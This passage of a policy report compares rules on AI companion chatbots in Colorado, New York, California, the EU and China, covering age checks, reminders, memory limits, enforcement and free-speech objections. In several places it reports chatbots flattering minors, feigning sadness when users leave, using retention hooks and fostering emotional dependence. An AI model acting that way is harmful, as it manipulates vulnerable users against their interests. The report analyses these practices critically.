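The states also differ over how much an operator must know about a user's age. Several of the March bills protected children only if the company was nearly certain that they were minors or if their accounts identified them as minors. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called this a "technical loophole". Chamber of Progress criticised such provisions for the opposite reason, arguing that Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on how people use their products. Satisfying both critics is hard because an operator must learn something about who is a child to treat children differently.

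No regulator or user appears to have won a case under any of the three laws already in force. California's attorney general could probably enforce SB 243 through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers breaches of other statutes. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI shows that states can also sue without a law on AI companions.

### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado will probably provide the best test of whether regulators can learn something useful from reporting. Its Chatbot Safety Act, which the governor signed on 29 May 2026 according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators must estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and report each year to the attorney general. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*,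 the office can add any measures needed to judge whether the safeguards work.

Colorado proposed detailed rules on 11 August. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) lists the figures operators would have to report, including users' ages, the outcomes of crisis referrals and the time taken to resolve them. These figures could show whether a referral had any effect, but not how many people the software missed. All three invented operators could therefore hide their worst failures unless the attorney general added a measure of missed cases.

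Colorado's draft rules close the gap on age in California's law. An operator could not simply accept the birth date a user enters, and would have to reconsider its estimate of the user's age if new signs suggested a different one. It also could not accept only government ID as proof of age. For minors, the AI notice would stay on screen continuously, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

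Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that parents objected to phrases in the Act such as "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures", which they think leave too much to the companies. One parent who sought the legislation was Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI.

The rules were still proposals when the public hearing took place in late October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained of possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

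### Do reminders reduce attachment or harm?

All twelve laws are based on the assumption that telling people they are talking to AI does some good. In February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo challenged that assumption in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that reminders will do little for people who knowingly chose a chatbot. These users have no false belief for a notice to correct.

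Much of the evidence from users supports this. Replika's users knew it was software and mourned it anyway. Some people may confide in a companion because it is not a person who could judge them, so a reminder that it is software might make it more appealing to them.

The claim that reminders can hurt is more speculative. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness. Campos-Castillo also cites the final message of a young person who died by suicide, who wrote of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. One message cannot show that a reminder would have made matters worse, but it is a reason to be careful about telling a suicidal user mid-conversation that the companion isn't real. The researchers think reminders may be less risky when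 the conversation is less emotional.

Supporters of the laws do not appear to have answered the two researchers directly, but in California they made a different case for reminders. The psychiatrists' association presented clear notices as part of an effort to prevent excessive use and addiction-like responses in minors. The Transparency Coalition wanted frequent notices because, it argued, young people are especially easily drawn in. Disclosure is also clearly useful when a chatbot makes false claims, since a child who believed a character's claim to be a psychotherapist, as in Garcia's suit, would need to be told the truth.

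That is a good argument for an honest answer and a clear notice at the start, but it doesn't show that repeated reminders weaken an attachment. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, predicts in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that people will ignore the reminders as they ignore cookie banners.

California's three-hour interval also makes its reminder easy to miss. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, people use Character.AI for an average of about two hours a day, so a typical user would never see the reminder, even if they spent those two hours in a single sitting. Character.AI had already promised a notice after one hour when Garcia sued in 2024.

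Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns users to different reminders, or to none, and measures attachment, distress and time spent. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the pair want researchers to study emotional dependence and the wording of reminders. Legislators have required reminders before their effects are known.

### The federal inquiry

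The federal government can obtain the information that SB 243 leaves out. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without first accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* lists the questions, which include how companies earn income from engagement, test for harm, approve characters, enforce age limits and use what people say in conversation.

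Complete answers could show whether a company measured dependence, found that a feature caused it, and kept that feature because it improved retention. However, the public learns only what the FTC chooses to release. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that a forthcoming report could give legislators better evidence than anecdotes and would guide the agency's enforcement, though he signalled caution at first. The FTC does not appear to have published the report yet.

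The FTC has opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over broader AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

### Federal bills and the attempt to override the states

Several bills in Congress would regulate companions nationally. ITIF describes where they stood in August 2026.

| Bill | Main provisions | Progress by August 2026 |
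|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Verify ages and ban AI companions for minors | Passed a Senate committee in April |
| KIDS Act | Refer users in crisis to help; reduce harm to minors from design features | Passed the House in June |
| CHATBOT Act | Give parents control over time limits, rewards and notifications; ban targeted advertising | Introduced in April |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Set different rules for different kinds of chatbot; apply protective settings to minors' accounts | Introduced in July |
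| People-First Chatbot Act | Require safety assessments; bar false claims to hold a professional licence | Introduced in July |

The GUARD Act is the strictest proposal on attachment, but it would require every adult to prove their age and would cut teenagers off from companions they are already attached to. The CHATBOT Act is one of the few proposals that would change how operators earn money. ITIF opposes the act's advertising ban because it thinks advertising pays for free services that poorer families use.

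In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so blocking one would take a court ruling or a federal law that overrides it. MLex reported in June 2026 that efforts to block state AI laws were faltering.

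The best argument for overriding the state laws is that companies face different rules for the same product. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that states have no shared definition of a chatbot, so two similar apps can have different duties. The cost of compliance falls hardest on small companies. If adapting an app to all the laws cost $1 million, that would be less than 0.5% of one month's app revenue for ChatGPT, but about 19% of a month's revenue for Character.AI in 2026. Attached users might also suffer if a small operator closed or withdrew from a state.

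Industry critics also argue that compliance spending does little to protect children. This is plausible for repeated reminders, which have little evidence behind them, but less convincing for crisis protocols, because a chatbot that recognises a suicidal teenager can at least offer help. Most of the twelve laws also require broadly the same first step, so an operator can often build one system that meets the strictest version. A single national law would reduce the remaining cost, but if it replaced the state laws with something close to SB 243, users in Washington would lose their limits on manipulation and Colorado's attorney general might lose the power to ask what happened after a referral.

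## New York and the European Union: limits on simulated relationships with minors

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits a companion chatbot from telling a teenager that it missed her. Disclosure laws allow such messages, even if the operator reminds her every three hours that the companion is software. The European Commission had proposed similar limits in September in a bill called the KIDS Act. Both measures regulate how a chatbot may relate to a child, which is much harder to define than a notice and much closer to what companion companies sell.

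### What New York prohibits

The New York State Senate's law *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars operators from providing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to users under 18.

| Subject | What the chatbot may not do |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions; mislead minors about its mechanical nature |
| Relationships | State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority |
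| Emotional engagement | Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals; flatter the user; raise the user's emotions unprompted |
| Memory | Use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy, withdrawal from others or avoidance of professional or adult help |
| Dangerous and sexual content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; produce sexually explicit material |
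| Engagement | Put engagement ahead of its own guardrails |
| Other features | Simulate companionship in further ways that the attorney general lists by regulation |

Few people would defend a chatbot that encourages self-harm or secrecy, so the dispute is over the rules limiting expressions of warmth. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the sponsor's memo justifies these rules with the example of chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. De Freitas would also remove simulated sadness. But New York also bans chatbots from giving children opinions, even when asked, so a tutoring chatbot that picks the better of two essay openings might break the law. The Future of Privacy Forum, which Brinsa cites, asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or prohibited flattery.

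The ban applies to a feature that does any of these things "at any point" in an interaction, so a single bad reply might violate it. No operator can guarantee perfect compliance, as OpenAI's under-18 test scores show.

California chose a more forgiving standard in September 2026 with SB 1119, which generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. It also requires a risk assessment and an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Legislators had cut audits from SB 243 a year earlier. An operator in California can therefore defend itself by pointing to a process it followed, while in New York it has to defend what its chatbot told a particular child.

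### Which chatbots and which users

New York's law covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the company sells it as a companion. ChatGPT fits this definition. Chatbots for customer service, research, efficiency or technical help are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. Businesses may use any system internally.

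The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the bill, objected that it would cover tutoring, language-learning and coding tools that pose none of the dangers of a companion. The enacted exemptions may exempt a tutoring tool limited to algebra, but not a general assistant that a child uses to study it.

The California committee that analysed SB 243 had wanted general assistants covered. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) gives a further reason to cover them: the risks come from the same technology and design, whether or not a company markets its chatbot as a companion. But New York combined broad coverage with a long list of banned behaviour, and broad coverage is easier to justify when that list is short.

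In New York, operators may offer the restricted features only to users they have established to be adults. An operator that never asks users' ages must therefore withhold those features from everyone, which reverses SB 243's incentive to avoid finding out.

Until the attorney general's regulations on age checks take effect, an operator can take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be under 18. It must offer at least two age-check methods, one of which either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep a record.

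### Enforcement and the January deadline

The attorney general enforces the law, and injured users cannot sue under it. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, two and a half times the maximum Florida is seeking from OpenAI. The attorney general can also seek damages, the surrender of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data "and any algorithm trained in such data". In the Character.AI bankruptcy, the states had to rely on old FTC settlements to argue for such destruction.

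Under the law, a company cannot use its terms of service to shift liability to the user, and a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. It is less clear whether executives can be held liable, because the law defines a "responsible party" as an operator or an individual who controls the operator's compliance, but never uses the term again.

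The restrictions take effect on 1 January 2027, nine weeks after the signing. From that day, a companion that has called itself a 16-year-old's boyfriend will have to stop doing so, and stop using what she told it in earlier sessions. Replika's users suffered when their companions changed in this way, yet New York does not require operators to warn teenagers or help them through the change. A warning would not prolong any danger, because the date is already fixed.

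### What European law already provides

As of May 2026, the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions, according to the European Parliament's research service (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). Other laws apply in part, including the data protection rules under which Italy fined Replika's maker.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned two relevant practices since 2 February 2025. A company may not use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It also may not distort people's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual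 turnover, whichever is higher.

The threshold of significant harm makes these bans difficult to use against ordinary retention tactics. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people for about 80 extra seconds. A regulator would have to show that many such delays added up to serious harm, such as months of lost sleep. The list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness, although a court might treat severe isolation as a social situation. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble".

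Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California has a similar test, and under either law it may well be obvious to an adult who has paid for an AI partner.

Europeans seeking compensation will increasingly turn to the new Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A chatbot released earlier can come under the directive if its maker substantially modifies it, and replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change.

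The directive treats software as a product even when people use it online, a question American courts have not yet settled. It covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user who develops depression that needs treatment might therefore have a claim, but one who grieves for a changed companion without becoming ill probably would not. The directive does not treat information as a product, so an operator might argue that a harmful reply is only information. Judge Conway similarly distinguished design defects from ideas in Garcia's case.

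Claimants can also seek evidence from the operator through the court. Suppose a 16-year-old in France needs hospital treatment for depression after using an AI companion for six months. Her parents would first have to present enough evidence, such as chat logs and medical records, to make their claim plausible. They could then ask the court to order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its tests for dependence. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and would protect trade secrets.

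If the operator refused to comply, the court would presume that the product was defective, and the operator would have to prove otherwise. The parents would still need to show that the defect caused the illness. A court can also presume causation, but only if technical or scientific complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove and the claimants show that it is likely. That could matter a great deal in a case about a language model, because it is hard to trace an illness to one training decision.

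### The KIDS Act proposal

The KIDS Act would add duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the boundary between the two categories is hard to predict but matters little, because both carry the same duties.

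The central duty is to avoid features that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The duty's wording is narrower, so an operator could still offer minors a friendly companion if its design was unlikely to make them emotionally dependent.

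By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch on built-in chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them.

Micro and small enterprises would not have to monitor risks after release. The EU usually counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The company behind a free app with many teenage users could therefore be exempt, even though dependence may appear only after months of use.

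Children under 13 could use these chatbots only through tools that let parents enable and control access. The bill protects them less here than on social media, where they generally could not hold an account. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions how much parents can do. In a June 2026 survey of 970 French children and teenagers, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general AI chatbots at least weekly, but parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with these tools.

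In the same survey, half of teenagers who regularly used AI companions had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents. Galissaire cautions that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out AI companions.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says the bill reverses the burden of proof, requiring platforms to show that their services are safe by design. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, describes compliance plans, independent audits, investigations that end within 90 days and fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. But these provisions seem aimed at very large online platforms, a status EU law reserves for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI and Replika have fewer than that worldwide.

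Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that companions and chatbots would instead come under the authorities that enforce the AI Act. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, supports covering companions and general chatbots together. It also wants clearly defined protections and independent verification.

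If the bill passes, it could also help injured families. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If a court accepted Article 14 as such a rule, a family that proved a breach might not need to prove separately that the design was defective.

Public consultation on the bill closed on 26 November, and the European Commission will send a summary to the European Parliament and the Council of member states, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Both must agree on a text before the bill becomes law. Parliament may push for stricter rules on access, since in 2025 it called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, according to its *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

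### A companion that remembers a bad day

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her AI companion at nine on Monday evening that her friends had a party without her and that she feels miserable. At four on Tuesday afternoon, she opens the app again for help with chemistry. There is no decision on such a case under either regime, but the texts suggest these results.

| What the companion does on Tuesday | New York law | KIDS Act as proposed |
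|---|---|---|
| Answers the chemistry question | Allowed | Allowed |
| Responds kindly when she mentions the party again, and suggests talking to a friend or parent | Probably allowed, as a direct response to her message | Probably allowed |
| Asks, unprompted, whether she is still sad about the party | Prohibited as use of an old confidence and as an unprompted emotional question | Prohibited by default, as reuse of an earlier conversation |
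| Adds that it worried about her all night | Also prohibited as a claim to human emotion | Probably prohibited if it is part of a pattern likely to create dependence |
| Asks whether she is safe, because on Monday she mentioned suicide | Apparently prohibited | Allowed if safety requires it |

The unprompted question is the hardest case. A good teacher might ask it, and a lonely teenager might be glad to be remembered. But it could also bring her back to the app every afternoon for a conversation she might otherwise have had with a friend. Roeingh gives a similar example in which no single message looks harmful: a companion remembers a child's loneliness, says it missed the child and promises always to be there.

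A chatbot that claims to have worried all night about a teenager is easier to judge, because the claim is false and gives the teenager a reason to feel responsible for the software. A chatbot can acknowledge that an experience sounds painful without pretending to have suffered over it.

New York's memory rule has no exception for emergencies, which looks like a drafting mistake. A companion might have to ignore a suicidal message from the night before. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the less extreme example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next. New York's earlier law on AI companions, which requires a suicide protocol, remains in force, but an operator could not be sure that it permits a follow-up question a day later. The attorney general could offer guidance before January, though changing the memory rule would probably take an amendment.

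Removing memory may also remove some of the benefit. De Freitas suggested that a lack of memory might be one reason the chatbot in the University of British Columbia trial did not relieve loneliness. No trial described so far has isolated the effect of memory, so New York and the Commission are both regulating it without that evidence.

### Whether a company can test for dependence

New York bans listed features whether or not they cause dependence. This makes violations easier to prove, because no one has to measure dependence, but the ban also covers harmless replies. The KIDS Act targets the harm more directly, but its standard of "likely to create emotional dependencies" requires predicting whether dependence will develop.

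A company could predict to some extent whether a proposed feature would make users dependent by running a trial with and without it. Kirk and colleagues detected the effect of a chatbot's warmth on users' sadness at parting in a four-week trial. If a feature raised the share of dependent users from 2% to 3%, a company would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Chai used larger groups than that to test its engagement rewards, so large companies could test for dependence if the law required it.

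However, Chai ran its tests on customers of a live product, and companies required by law to assess a companion before release would need volunteers. Parents and ethics committees would have good reason to refuse a trial designed to find out whether a companion makes children dependent. Results from adults may not apply to children, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A month is also too short to detect dependence that takes a year to develop.

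Operators could more easily test for behaviour that plausibly leads to dependence. Roeingh's examples are a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Similarly, the advocacy group Public Citizen's *Model State Law* defines "companionship nudging" as prompting a user to return for emotional support or companionship. An auditor can count such messages in simulated conversations. A chatbot that passed this test could still make some users dependent just by being constantly available, so regulators would also need chatbots to be monitored after release.

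### Age checks and the adults left out

Laws that protect only minors make operators sort users by age. The privacy risk is especially high for AI companions, because an identity document could link a real name to months of intimate conversation. Agustín Reyna, the director of BEUC, warned that age verification raises "serious privacy and data protection concerns of its own". The technology trade group CCIA Europe told Reuters that large stores of age and family data would attract criminals.

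New York requires operators to delete the information they collect for age checks and to offer a choice of verification methods. The European Commission is developing an open-source verification tool, which it describes as privacy-preserving and expects to release by the end of the year. Deletion protects users because a company cannot lose or sell records it no longer has, and Character.AI's bankruptcy showed the risk of keeping them. But users have to trust the operator to delete the records, and children may still get past the checks. Australia's online safety regulator reported in August that teenagers were finding fairly easy ways around that country's social media ban.

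Adults must either prove their age or accept the restricted version. In New York, the widow whose companion uses her late husband's turns of phrase would lose that relationship if she refused an age check. If she passed, the operator could offer her every feature on the list, including pleas not to leave, subject to general consumer law. The KIDS Act's duties likewise apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18.

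Neither approach does much for adults who are attached to a companion. The Commission's Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection proposal from autumn 2026, may eventually help. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. A separate rule for adults could be much narrower than New York's list. For example, it could ban companions from falsely claiming distress when a user tries to leave, but still let adults choose a companion that flatters them and remembers everything.

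### Free-speech objections in the United States

New York's law is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a disclosure law would be, because it restricts what a chatbot may express. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. No court appears to have ruled on the law yet.

A court would first have to decide whether chatbot output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case. If it is, the ban on personal opinions restricts speech because of its content, and New York would normally have to show that the ban serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. The Court's 2025 decision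 upholding age checks on pornography sites may not help New York much, because it concerned material that minors have no constitutional right to see.

New York would have to defend each of the twelve restrictions separately. It has good evidence for stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide or secrecy. It can defend the rule against posing as a human as a ban on deceiving children about a product. The evidence for the ban on flattery is weaker, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that affirming replies had only a small effect, and they studied adults. The memory rule looks more like a privacy law, but a court could still strike it down, as the Supreme Court did in 2011 with a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing.

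The law's supporters have mostly answered by pointing to deaths. Hochul cited "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, 2026). Alex Bores sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, which passed it unanimously. When asked about opposition from business, he brought up Adam Raine (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). These replies explain why the state wants to act, but not why a chatbot must withhold an opinion about an essay.

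If a court struck down the ban on opinions, the law's severability clause would keep the other restrictions in force. A ruling that all chatbot output is fully protected speech would be far more damaging, because New York would then have to justify nearly every restriction under the most demanding constitutional test.

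## China's rules on human-like AI services

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services protect both adults and minors, while New York and the European Commission limit simulated relationships for minors but not for most adults. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures prohibit operators from aiming to make users of any age dependent. But they give little protection to users who lose a companion, and the country's two largest AI apps shut down their companion characters as the rules took effect.

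### Which services count

Article 2 of the Measures covers services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. 国家インターネット情報弁公室's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A chemistry tutor that becomes a pupil's confidant could therefore lose its exemption. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers them unlikely to apply to companies based abroad.

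The Measures do not define how long or how emotional an interaction must be to fall under them. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still a draft. An interaction would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies accordingly, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. An assistant that detects that a user is upset and softens its next answer would meet the first two. Hong's test would therefore cover most good chatbots unless regulators also considered how long the interaction lasted.

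### What operators must do

Article 8 prohibits operators from pandering to users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer, and from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 prohibits operators from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

Internal records can reveal such aims. In an earlier criminal case over the app Alien Chat, a first-instance court found that two defendants wanted the model to produce obscene conversations, based on the instructions they had given it, according to 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026). A user-retention target would be weaker evidence, since users also stay with a companion that helps them.

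Under Article 18, operators must tell all users that they are talking to AI. If an operator finds that a user is becoming dependent, it must also display a prominent reminder that AI generates the replies. Operators must remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, whereas California requires its reminder, every three hours, only for users the operator knows are minors.

Article 13 requires the chatbot to produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help when the user shows extreme emotion. If a user faces a major financial loss or clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the article requires the operator to step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires operators to collect users' ages and contact details for these people.

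Article 19 requires the operator to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by button, voice or keyword, and forbids obstructing the user by continuing the conversation. This would prohibit the "one more thing" hook used in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, whether or not users complained about it.

Minors get the strictest protection. Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18 and requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 can use any other human-like service. Operators must identify minors and offer a restricted mode in which guardians can receive risk alerts, see a summary of the minor's use, block characters and limit spending. For older people, Article 15 requires only guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help.

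Under Article 16, an operator needs clear consent or a legal basis to share users' conversations with a third party, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from those conversations. Chinese law generally treats health information as sensitive, so a user's account of depression would probably qualify, but an account of a quarrel with a friend might not. Users can also copy and delete their chat histories.

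### When a companion changes or disappears

Article 20 requires an operator that stops providing a human-like service to tell users in advance or, if it cannot, to promptly publish a notice that the service has stopped. The article sets no minimum notice period and does not require the operator to give reasons, refund users, transfer the companion to another service or support people in distress. The only practical help for users is their right under Article 16 to copy their chats.

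The duty also depends on what counts as stopping a service. Article 20 does not mention updates that change a companion's personality or the removal of a single feature, such as the one Replika users grieved over in 2023. Under Article 24, an operator that finds a serious safety risk may have to restrict functions immediately and must keep records, but it does not have to explain the change to users. Article 22 requires a safety assessment for officials if new technology significantly changes a service, so the state may learn of a major model change that the operator does not have to announce to users.

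In 2024, a user whom 中国新闻周刊 calls Wu Han created a gentle "older sister" character on a chatbot. In April 2026, the character turned cold and refused a hug, saying Wu was too young. Wu guessed that the platform had begun adjusting to the new rules but had no way to know.

ByteDance and Alibaba gave notice before removing characters from their assistants, Doubao and Qwen. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Doubao told users on Friday 3 July that its characters would go offline on 15 July, citing "product function adjustments". Qwen's notice came the next morning and set 10 July as the closing date for human-like and user-made characters. Qwen users therefore had six days' notice, compared with twelve for Doubao users and the fifteen OpenAI gave GPT-4o users.

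The companies also treated chat histories differently. Doubao's users could view and export theirs until 15 October, according to Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that ByteDance also let them move their data to Maoxiang, its own companion app. This helped users and kept them as ByteDance's customers. According to Qwen's notice, users would lose access to earlier conversations after the shutdown.

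Yang Shuming, another pseudonymous user, had cloned her boyfriend's voice after he died in a road accident in late June. Four days after she finished the character, she learned that it would disappear, and said she felt she had lost him again. Article 20 would require ByteDance to tell her when the character would disappear, but not to give her a way to keep it. ByteDance might argue that it owed her no notice because Doubao itself was still running.

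### What officials learn and the public does not

An operator must assess the safety of its human-like service and report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service, adds related functions or makes a major technical change. It must also do so when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, when the service poses a risk to national security or the public interest, or when officials ask. The provincial office reviews the reports each year and can order a new assessment or inspect the operator if the operator failed to assess the service properly. App stores must check an app's assessments and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

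| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Crisis detection, hours of use, users' ages, training data, complaints and safety repairs (Articles 22–23) | Provincial CAC office, which shares it with other agencies |
| Details of the algorithm (Article 26) | CAC; the public sees a filing number and a short description |
| Status of assessments and filings (Article 25) | App stores |
| Result of a complaint (Article 21) | The person who complained |
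| Notice that a service is ending (Article 20) | Users |
| Criticism of an operator that broke the rules (Article 30) | The public, if officials choose to publish it |

These reports give officials far more information than California's annual count of crisis referrals. An official could notice, for example, that an app's teenage users chat for six hours a day and ask why. But the Measures do not require anyone to publish the assessments, so parents choosing an app could not see this, and researchers cannot check whether the CAC missed a danger or ignored it. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the assessment also has no separate category for emotional dependence, so officials would have to infer it from hours of use and general safety measures.

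Officials first apply the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws provide none, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the operator refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and can fine it 10,000–100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000–200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health.

The maximum fine is about $30,000. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reports that the companion app Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025. That fine would cost them less than half a day's revenue, so the power to close a service matters much more. Closing a service would also hurt users who are attached to it. The Measures give injured people no right to sue and no share of any fine.

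### From the December draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* provides an English translation of the draft. Compared with the draft, the final text softened many duties but added fines and a ban on virtual partners for minors.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
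|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions for tools |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation and the company alerts a contact | The company offers help and alerts a contact |
| Dependence | Assess every user's emotions and degree of dependence | Warn users found to be dependent |
| After two hours | Prompt the user to pause | Prompt the user to watch the time |
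| Model training | Separate consent for any conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of relatives | Guidance and warnings |
| Deleting a minor's chats | Guardians may request it | No such right for guardians |
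| Loss of service | Notice and other measures when functions go offline or the service fails | Notice when the service stops |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000–200,000 yuan |

The change to the training data rule helps companies most. Geopolitechs explains that nearly all Chinese consumer AI products train on users' conversations unless people opt out, and that requiring separate consent would make such data almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would weaken the consent requirement.

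Loosening some of the draft's other requirements benefits users. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Without the ban on imitating older people's relatives, a 70-year-old widower may keep a companion that speaks like his wife. The narrower rule on loss of service has less merit, because the draft covered functions taken offline and so would have applied more clearly to the characters that Doubao and Qwen removed.

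### How companies and regulators have acted

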